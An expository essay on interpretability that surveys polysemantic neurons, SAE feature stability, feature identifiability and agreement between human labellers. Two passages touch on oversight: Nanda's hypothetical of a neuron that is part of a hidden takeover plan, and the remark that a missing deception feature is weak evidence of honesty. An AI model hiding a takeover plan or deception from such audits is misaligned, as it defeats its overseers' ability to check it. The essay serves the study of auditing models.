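In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They had usually found simple explanations for neurons that looked mysterious at first. But they rejected the idea that serious investigation would reveal an understandable concept for every neuron, and gave 4e:55 as an example.

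Their evidence came from feature visualisation, in which a program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the neuron responds strongly. If the program also optimises for differences between its images, it produces a varied set. For 4e:55, the set showed the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The researchers concluded that the neuron was responding to these things themselves, not to some subtle property they shared.

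Writers for general readers repeated this claim. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* includes the caution "as far as anyone can tell". Another version of the article, *What are polysemantic neurons?*, omits the caution and gives the varied images as the reason we know the neuron is not responding to a shared feature.

But the images do not establish that. They show that the neuron responds to different kinds of object, and different objects can have the same outline. Someone who only names the object in each image will miss any outline they share.

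In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the reading he had helped to write. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and he presents the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. He had seen the images for 4e:55 hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might show, and his answer was a V shape.

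He then pointed to other images that fit. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and reports that rounded shapes have the opposite effect on the neuron. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

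Cammarata thinks he and others had overlooked a family of neurons that each respond to one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. By his count, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred of them. When he can't make sense of a neuron, he now asks how he would describe it to someone without using groups of nouns.

### Whether the observer or the neuron is at fault

Cammarata concludes that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim more about the observer than about the neuron. It may mean only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes a similar point using entropy. Someone who has never heard of entropy might notice that a quantity rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and decide that the quantity must be polysemantic.

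Cammarata's own experiments suggest that the difficulty of interpreting neurons depends partly on the observer and partly on the network's architecture. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since trained versions with an improved architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Better tools helped him read the old network, but they don't explain the whole difference, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.

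Some neurons may also lack a label of their own because they contribute only part of a feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same classifier and finds that some seemingly uninterpretable neurons contribute to interpretable features. It also finds curve detectors that examining neurons one at a time could not reveal. A labeller who insisted on finding a single common property for one of those neurons might well invent one.

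### Telling a discovered property from an invented one

Inventing a common property is easy, because any two things have something in common. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, proved in the 1960s, makes this exact. It counts every subset of a set of *n* objects as a property that the subset's members share. There are $2^n$ subsets, and any two objects appear together in $2^{n-2}$ of them. By this count, a cat's face shares exactly as many properties with a snail's shell as with the front of a car. Without some limit on what counts as a property, a search will always find a shared one, so finding one is no evidence about the neuron.

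Cammarata chose "V shape" after looking at the images, as people do with most hypotheses, good and bad. The test of the label is how it does on images that played no part in choosing it. It has to exclude some of them. "Has edges" would cover cats, cars and flames, but nobody could learn anything from it. And if it is to replace "cat or car front", it has to be right about images on which the two labels disagree. Here is how the reported cases compare:

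| Image | Expected if "cat or car front" | Expected if "V shape" | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox's face | Inactive | Active | Active |
| V-shaped flame | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Corner of a pool table | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Dobermann's face | Inactive | Unclear | Inactive |

The flame and the pool table support the new label well, but the fox supports it less because foxes look rather like cats. The snail's shell does not help in choosing between the labels, since nobody would expect a detector of cats and cars to respond to it.

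Whether the dobermann counts for or against a label depends on the label's exact wording. Hindustan Times describes the neuron as identifying pointy objects. A dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often has pointed ears, so a reader with only that label might have expected the neuron to respond to it. The dobermann counts as a success for the label "V shape" only if the definition excludes it and was written without the dobermann in mind.

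The effect of rounded shapes is better evidence. The label "cat or car front" gives no reason to expect round objects to push the neuron in the opposite direction, but they would if the neuron contrasted pointed outlines with rounded ones.

All the supporting cases in the table are V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. A tester should also try cats and cars that are not V-shaped, such as a flat-faced Persian cat or an old Volkswagen Beetle seen from the front. If the neuron responded strongly to those, it would be detecting something about cats and cars besides the outline. Plain drawings of a V, with no fur, eyes or shine, would show how much of the response comes from the outline. The 2020 images include whiskers and furry legs, so the outline may not produce the whole response.

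A defender of the old label can extend it to "cat, car front, fox, flame or pool-table corner". The longer label fits only because it lists cases people have already reported, and it doesn't help predict which new images will activate the neuron. Supporters of the "V" label could likewise stretch "V" to cover whatever activates the neuron. To prevent this, researchers can write down the label first, have someone who doesn't know the neuron's responses choose new images, and count how often the label correctly predicts whether the neuron activates.

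*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) similarly proposes that any reading of neurons should specify the population of inputs it applies to, its unit and its resolution. It notes that earlier readings were lists of neurons with no stated threshold, and that they did not carry over from one study to the next.

Cammarata gives another example, from a frontier language model, in which he had less freedom to make the label fit. One neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded addresses contained words with "pr" in them, and the Bengali also fit. Decoding follows fixed rules, so he could not have adjusted its result to suit the label.

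Even here, a less interesting label may fit. Base64 encodes text three characters at a time, and when a lower-case word such as "print" begins one of these groups, its code starts with "cHJ". The neuron may therefore have learned "pr" and "cHJ" as two separate spellings. The code changes when "pr" falls elsewhere in the group; "apr", for example, becomes "YXBy". A neuron that also responded to the codes for "pr" in other positions would probably be tracking the decoded letters.

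### One main job in a language model

Cammarata makes a larger claim about language models, which are generative. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activation, and each sign counts as a separate "neuron pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

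For comparison, Cammarata cites the 2023 OpenAI project he started to label GPT-2's neurons, which found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The two percentages measure different things. In the OpenAI project, a neuron passed if GPT-4's short explanation captured more than half of the variance in its activity, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 did. In the new audit, a pole needs one main job, and related offshoots do not count against it. The models and labelling tools also differ, and separating the two poles removes one way for a neuron to look mixed.

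Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023, and used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons. He now thinks about 70 per cent of them have just one main meaning. The margin of error is only about four percentage points either way, and the model has not changed, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better labelling, a more lenient standard or both. The figures alone cannot show how much each contributed.

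Cammarata notes that a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds, more weakly, to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The label "Titanic" would not predict those responses, so the neuron could fail the 2023 measure and still count as having one main function under another standard. Some of its other responses seemed unrelated until he found that the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The audit tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

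### How loosely one meaning can be defined

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK, several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata had already conceded part of this in the essay. He writes that the 90 per cent figure depends on how far one counts weak activations and on what one views as "one thing". For example, an auditor has to decide whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. He doubts that such decisions matter much, and says he kept a number in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without one. He cares more about why several things share a neuron. In the sets he has examined more closely, he estimates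 that closer to 97 per cent are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered, though he warns that the samples are small.

"Not an arbitrary mixture" is a much weaker claim than "one meaning", as one of his own examples shows. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself" as well. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. But "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", so the neuron's inputs have no spelling in common. Unlike in the V-shape example, no single property replaces the list of inputs. The history of training explains how the list came about, but anyone who wants to predict the neuron's activity still needs all of it.

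Nanda's objection is therefore right if "one meaning" requires a single property that predicts when the neuron will be active. Cammarata's evidence still counts against the view that networks group unrelated things only because they rarely occur together. He can be right about that even if many neurons need labels with several parts.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately odd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The label "pointed objects" would be correct, but a reader would learn nothing about the plan from it. Even *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful commentary on the essay, accepts that Cammarata may have misinterpreted a correct result.

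In November 2026, Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and coauthors released *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. In one test of how many neurons a model needs at once, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer for each token and set the rest to zero. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised loss by only 2.9 per cent.

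*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a correct label, explaining one prediction of the largest model might require combining a great many labels. The test also does not show that labellers can ignore weak activations, because a neuron can be among the strongest for a token while far below its own maximum.

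The same study found that a neuron can look selective because of the inputs it receives. Neurons inside experts seemed to respond to unusually few distinct tokens, but only when the researchers measured them on the tokens that the model had sent to those experts. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from how the tokens were grouped. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. It has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure directly.

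## Why several sets of features can fit one model

Ruling out every other label for a "smile" feature doesn't show that the feature itself is the right thing to label, because a different set of features might describe the same faces equally well and have no "smile" feature. Features are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as their order or sign. For example, it makes no difference whether "smile" is dimension 3 or dimension 7, or whether its values rise or fall as the mouth turns up. If the features are not identifiable, training could just as well have produced others that people would label differently.

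### Turning the axes of a face model

Suppose a face model has two latent dimensions, $z_1$ for smile and $z_2$ for age, and draws each independently from a standard bell curve. The probability density of a point is then

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the point's distance from the centre. The cloud of points is round, so turning it changes nothing. Call the rotation *R* and turn the cloud by 45 degrees, so that *z*′ = *Rz*:

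$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The rotated dimensions are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A second decoder that first undoes the rotation and then runs the original decoder generates the same faces with the same frequencies. A smiling, elderly face at (1, 1) in the first model is at (1.41, 0) in the second.

The two models look different to someone who labels them by latent traversal. Raising $z_1'$ by 1 adds about 0.71 to both smile and age, so the face gets older as it smiles more. Raising $z_2'$ by 1 adds about 0.71 to age and subtracts the same amount from smile. A labeller might call these dimensions "kindly old age" and "sternness", and both names would describe what the dimensions do. But no collection of generated faces could show which of the two models made it. This is true for a rotation of the latent dimensions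 by any other angle, so there are infinitely many such models.

The two decoders need to differ only in their first layer. If the original's first layer multiplies *z* by a matrix *W*, the second's can multiply *z*′ by $WR^{-1}$, and every later value is then identical. A "smile" axis in the first model is therefore no evidence that its later layers process smiling as a single feature.

### The impossibility theorem

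Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this difficulty is general. A representation is disentangled, roughly, if each latent dimension follows just one of the factors that vary in the data, such as age. Their theorem applies to any model with two or more independent latent dimensions whose values have a probability density. For every such model, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* that leave the distribution of *z* exactly as it was but make every new dimension depend on every old one:

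$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

The proof converts each dimension to a bell curve by matching percentiles, mixes the dimensions with a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries, and converts the result back. The theorem therefore also covers dimensions spread evenly between 0 and 1, even though their points fill a square, which looks different when rotated.

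A method that sees only images can't tell the original model from the mixed one, so the dimensions it learns must be entangled with those of at least one of the two. Locatello and colleagues accept that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Success then depends on whether the assumptions built into the method fit the data. The usual VAE encoder, for example, represents uncertainty separately for each dimension, which favours some orientations of the axes over others, but the favoured axes need not match "smile" and "age".

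### How much the random seed matters

The same researchers trained more than 12,000 models to see what happens in practice. They combined six VAE methods designed for disentanglement with six strengths of the term meant to produce it, seven image collections and 50 random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. They scored each model on six measures that compare its latent dimensions with the known factors behind the images.

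On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the researchers attribute the rest to the seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors. Settings chosen on one collection and measure matched or beat a random choice only 54.9 per cent of the time on a different collection and measure. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that what counts as disentangled can differ between measures.

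The images were mostly simple, such as drawn shapes and models of cars, and other methods may be less sensitive to the seed. Still, the names a labeller gives to features from a single training run may depend a lot on that run's seed.

### What makes features identifiable

The simplest way to fix the axes is to supply some labels during training, as Ross and colleagues did with their semi-supervised digit model. Training on examples marked as smiling or not smiling, for instance, can tie a dimension to smiling. But someone has to choose the concept in advance, so finding it in the model afterwards is not a discovery.

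Another way is to use an auxiliary variable, which is some further fact about each example, such as when or where it was recorded. Suppose the photographs come from a passport office and a comedy club. Age has a variance of 1 in both places, but smile has a variance of 1 at the office and 4 at the club. The covariance of the rotated dimensions, which is zero if they are independent, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_1', z_2') = \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{Var}(z_2) - \mathrm{Var}(z_1)\big).$$

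This value is 0 at the office but −1.5 at the club, so a method that requires independent dimensions in both places can reject the rotated axes. Locatello and colleagues consider data with temporal structure especially promising because of similar mathematical results. But the assumption of independence has to be true. If older visitors to the club laugh less, the method may still return a single answer, with axes that mix smile and age.

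Sparsity can also determine the axes. If most faces differ from the average in smile or in age, but rarely in both, the points form a cross instead of a round cloud. Describing nearly every face then takes only one number on the original axes but two on the rotated ones.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, apply a theorem of this kind to SAEs. Let *A* be the matrix whose *d* columns are the SAE's directions, and let each input activate at most *k* features. The theorem requires that two different lists of at most *k* active features never produce the same activation vector:

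$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'.$$

Given enough suitable examples, any two SAEs that meet this condition and reconstruct the examples perfectly must have the same features, up to order and scale. The theorem guarantees this for $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active at a time. For 16 features with three active, that is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the count has 363 digits.

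Far fewer examples can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 examples from 16 known features, and a TopK SAE recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. An SAE with the older sparsity penalty scored 0.63. But the researchers had given the TopK SAE the true number of features and the true *k*, which nobody knows for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another synthetic experiment in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with *k* set to 20 but only 23.4 per cent with *k* set to 50. Even the right settings wouldn't separate some features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, learning to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions.

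### SAEs trained with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much of an SAE's feature set stays the same when the random seed changes. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so as to maximize the average similarity of the pairs.

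The researchers measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoders as when they compared decoders, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

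The threshold is not very strict. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of just over 45 degrees, so "smile" and "kindly old age" from the face example would count as the same feature.

Many of the features without a partner had good labels. One feature responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, such as disclaimers and court documents. Its label scored 0.91 out of 1 in a test of whether the label could be used to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. The closest match in the other SAE had a label about punctuation and short connecting words, which scored 0.46. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have seen the legal feature. So a convincing label isn't evidence that another run would find the same feature.

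Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it turned up in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it turned up in at most 5 per cent. The results depended on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
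|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The original penalty gives the most repeatable features but the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found its features more stable than TopK's. Song and colleagues found the reverse on synthetic data, perhaps because their TopK SAE had the correct *k*. More training helps only up to a point. In the main TopK setting, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

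These unstable features matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing random sets of stable features with removing sets of unstable features four times as large, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones, while stable features more often had labels about phrases or broader groups of meaning.

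The unstable features resemble the rotated face model. Individually they rarely reappear, but together they span much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run found the plane but divided it up differently. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

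Other work gives both better and worse figures. Song and colleagues report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models and argue that researchers should prioritise consistency. Their figure is an average similarity, so it isn't comparable with the 42 per cent. For example, the average would also be 0.80 if 60 per cent of features matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the seed changes, and recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction.

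Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's features are stable, so stability must be checked separately. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the larger run, but only 29 per cent of its features closely matched that run's features. With 5 million tokens, the share was 2 per cent. In one moderately similar pair of features from another type of SAE, one feature's label was about medical topics and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

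### How features change as the dictionary grows

The researcher also chooses an SAE's dictionary size, which is the number of features it has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible features.

The first experiment put features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which showed that they carried information it had been missing. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. Other features from the larger SAE mostly repeated what the smaller one already had, in finer or different combinations.

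Sparsity encourages a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn features for combinations of properties. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The larger SAE is sparser but has no single feature for "blue".

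Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE broke an "Einstein" feature into parts with labels such as "scientist", "famous people", "German" and "words starting with a capital E". This is good evidence that large SAEs learn compound features. It doesn't show that the parts are the model's basic units, because they come from another SAE, whose size the researchers also had to choose. The second SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing the SAE size that suits the task.

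Feature splitting is the breakup of a general feature into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for Base64 text split into three, one of them for digits. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "mathematics" splitting into "algebra", "geometry" and others. Each narrower label may be accurate, but a reader who sees only those labels could miss that the model also uses the general concept.

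Feature absorption is harder to notice. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. An accurate label would be "starts with S, except 'short' and any other absorbed words". A labeller who reads only activating examples will miss these exceptions. The language model may still represent the first letter of "short" even when the S feature is inactive.

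Jin and colleagues show why training favours these exceptions. Suppose the activation for "short" consists of an "S" part of size 3 and a word-specific part of size 4 at right angles to it. Two separate features incur a sparsity penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. One feature along the combined direction reconstructs the activation just as well, with a penalty of only √(3² + 4²) = 5. A TopK SAE also benefits, because it uses one active feature instead of two. The exception therefore arises because the SAE is trained to be sparse, and it provides little evidence about how the language model handles spelling.

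Jin and colleagues propose an extra penalty, calculated across many inputs at once, for using two similar directions where one would do. They prove that the penalty discourages splitting and absorption under a certain condition, which held in 88.1 per cent of the absorption cases they checked.

### Features as convenient coordinates

Defenders of human-friendly labels can reply that this is not a problem, because physicists also choose their coordinates for convenience. A physicist describing a block sliding down a ramp may point one axis along the ramp or keep both axes level and upright. The block slides the same way under either choice, and physicists don't ask which axes are the true ones. Paulo and Belrose view SAEs similarly, calling their features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space.

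The reply works for the two face models. An exact formula converts any face's values for smile and age in one model into values for "kindly old age" and "sternness" in the other, and back. An illustrator therefore loses nothing by choosing the axes that are easier to name, which is a good reason to prefer "smile".

The comparison with coordinates in physics works less well for SAEs, because two SAEs trained with different seeds each leave out part of the activations, and no exact formula converts one's features into the other's. The closest equivalent to a physicist's coordinate-free statement is probably a claim about a whole region of activation space, of the kind that Gerasimov and colleagues found in every run. Such a claim can hold across seeds even if the labels for individual features do not.

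A claim that a model uses a particular feature can't rest on a convenient choice of axes, because the axes can be part of the computation. Many networks set negative activations to zero, one neuron at a time, which turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the network's axes were turned by 45 degrees first, the same activations would be (0, −1.41). Setting negative values to zero would then give (0, 0), which would still be (0, 0) after turning the axes back, so the network would compute something else. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a feature may make a model's behaviour easy to predict without being one that the model uses.

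Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. This requires there to be one correct list. If an SAE has no feature for deception, training another with a different seed or a larger dictionary might still produce one, so the lack of such a feature is weak evidence that the model is honest.

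Combining several runs helps somewhat. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from separately trained SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and trained briefly from there. The resulting SAE was more stable and reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. But a feature can recur because every run has the same bias. For example, if sparsity favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, a hundred runs with different seeds may all learn "blue square".

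## Subjective judgement and agreement between labellers

Two people can look at the same evidence about a feature and label it differently. Whether that matters depends on what we mean by calling a label subjective.

### Two senses of "subjective"

A label can be subjective in the way colour words are. Calling a tomato red depends on human eyes, since a dog has trouble telling red from green. It also depends on vocabulary. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, where English has one. But people with ordinary colour vision who speak the same language hardly ever disagree about whether a ripe tomato is red.

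A label can also be subjective in that it is arbitrary, like a name on a paint chart. One designer might call a pale grey "Morning Mist" and another might call it "Oyster", and a customer who knew only the name could not pick out the right colour.

The argument for human-friendly labels requires labels to be subjective only in the way that "red" is. Such labels depend on their users' concepts but still describe the feature, whereas a label like "Morning Mist" mostly reflects the labeller. Agreement can help distinguish the two kinds, because competent labellers who share the relevant concepts should usually reach the same verdict independently when a label merely depends on those concepts, and only by luck when it is arbitrary.

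Labellers need to agree on which inputs fit a feature, but they don't need to word its label the same way. A lawyer might label a feature "warranty disclaimers" and a programmer might label it "licence boilerplate" while both pick out the same inputs.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. It can be misleading, because two judges who approve nearly every label will agree nearly every time, even if neither of them reads the examples. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

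$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same total for each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges sort 100 features into those with a clear label and those with none:

| | Second judge: clear | Second judge: none | Total |
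|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: clear | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First judge: none | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 80 of the 100 features, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. Each says "clear" 80 per cent of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. The low value makes sense because the judges agreed on only ten of the 30 features that at least one of them rejected.

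Raw agreement and kappa can rank two questions in opposite orders. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a language model answer the same questions about research papers. Their answers agreed 91.7 per cent of the time on whether a data repository was available and 69.8 per cent of the time on whether a paper cited its data. Kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.40 for the repository question and 0.52 for the citation question.

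A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each answer is. Two judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 82 per cent of features however many of them have a clear label. Kappa is 0.64 if half the features have a clear label, but only 0.25 if 95 per cent do. A low kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the totals for each verdict.

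### What happened with topic models

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. A topic model lists each topic's most probable words but doesn't name the topic, so a person reads those words and writes a label, much as labellers now do with top-activating examples.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether such topics made sense to people. In their word-intrusion task, people saw several of a topic's most probable words shuffled with one word from elsewhere, and had to find the intruder. This is easy with "moon, stars, mortgage, night, sky, sun", but if the topic's own words have nothing obvious in common, people can only guess. Models that predicted unseen documents better sometimes had topics that made less sense to people.

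Word intrusion tests whether a topic's words belong together, not whether its label is right. *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two topics from a survey about immigration. Both topics' word lists include the stems of "country", "illegal", "person", "deport" and "time". The survey's researchers labelled one topic as deportation after a short time in jail and the other as deportation without prison. An intruder would probably be easy to spot in either list, but that would not show whether the labels were correct.

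Hingmire and colleagues also criticise a 2008 history of computational linguistics, for which Hall and colleagues ran a topic model on the field's papers. Hall and colleagues named one topic "Classical MT" (machine translation) and another "Statistical MT", and concluded that machine translation had gone through a paradigm shift. The ten most probable words of the "Classical MT" topic include "japanese", "dictionary", "case" and "japan", but neither "classical" nor "translation". Someone else might have called it "Japanese language processing", and a fall in its popularity would then have looked like a change in which languages people studied. The conclusion is probably right, because the field did turn to statistical methods in the 1990s. But the names already implied much of it, and readers had no way to check them because Hall and colleagues did not explain how they chose them.

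Hingmire and colleagues studied how people arrive at labels by giving each of 36 participants the 25 most probable words from each of five topics. The topics came from computational linguistics papers, US Senate speeches or questions about software design. Participants labelled each topic, explained their choice, and rated their agreement with ten statements such as "This topic is easy to label".

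The reliability of these ratings was poor or moderate for eight of the 15 topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it ranged from 0.45 for a topic about freedom and religion to 0.96 for one about student loans. These figures are for the average rating of a group of 14 participants. The equivalent figures for a single participant are about 0.06 and 0.63.

Participants also labelled the same topic differently. For a topic with words such as "lock", "thread" and "transaction", one participant chose the label "Operating Systems", after a university course, while another thought of databases. For a topic about language models, one person wrote "BERT", the name of a particular model, and another wrote "Large language models".

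Hingmire and colleagues do not think such differences make a topic less interpretable. A list with "logic", "quantum", "formal" and "automata" may suggest different things to someone who knows formal semantics and someone who knows quantum physics, and each reading may be useful to that person. They are right that disagreement between people with different backgrounds doesn't show that labels are arbitrary. But then people with the same background should agree, and in this study they only partly did. The researchers recruited people with some experience of language processing to label the computational linguistics topics, and their labels for a topic about parsing (working out the grammar of a sentence) included "linguistic", "parser" and "data". The person who wrote "data" admitted to being unsure, so some of the disagreement came from a lack of competence.

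### How far raters agree about features

Many studies of latent features cannot measure agreement, because only one person judges each feature. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people judged whether 150 features of one language model were interpretable. They did not know which sparse autoencoder each feature came from, which is a good precaution, but each person rated a different set of 30.

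*From Input to Output* (2026) had two people rate the same interpretations of 40 SAE features, without seeing each other's answers or the system's scores. They agreed closely on how plausible the interpretations were, with a weighted kappa of 0.84, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. When sorting the features into categories, they chose the same one 70 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. Agreement on the plausibility of a given interpretation is a weaker test than agreement between labels written separately, because two people can both find an interpretation plausible even if neither would have thought of it.

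Jin and colleagues, who proposed the extra SAE penalty against splitting and absorption, ran a user study that comes closer to this. Three people each worked through 30 SAE features. For each feature, they read passages that activated it, wrote their own one-sentence explanation, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. GPT-5-mini made the same predictions from explanations that a language model had written. On average, a person's predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 per cent of the time.

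This is raw agreement. Jin and colleagues do not report kappa, but it would probably be high. In a sample task they print, six of the 15 new passages contain "round" or "circular", the words the feature responds to. If people and GPT-5-mini both typically mark 40 per cent of passages as active, chance agreement is 0.52 and kappa is about 0.94. Since people used their own explanations, this is fairly good evidence that differently worded labels can lead to the same verdicts.

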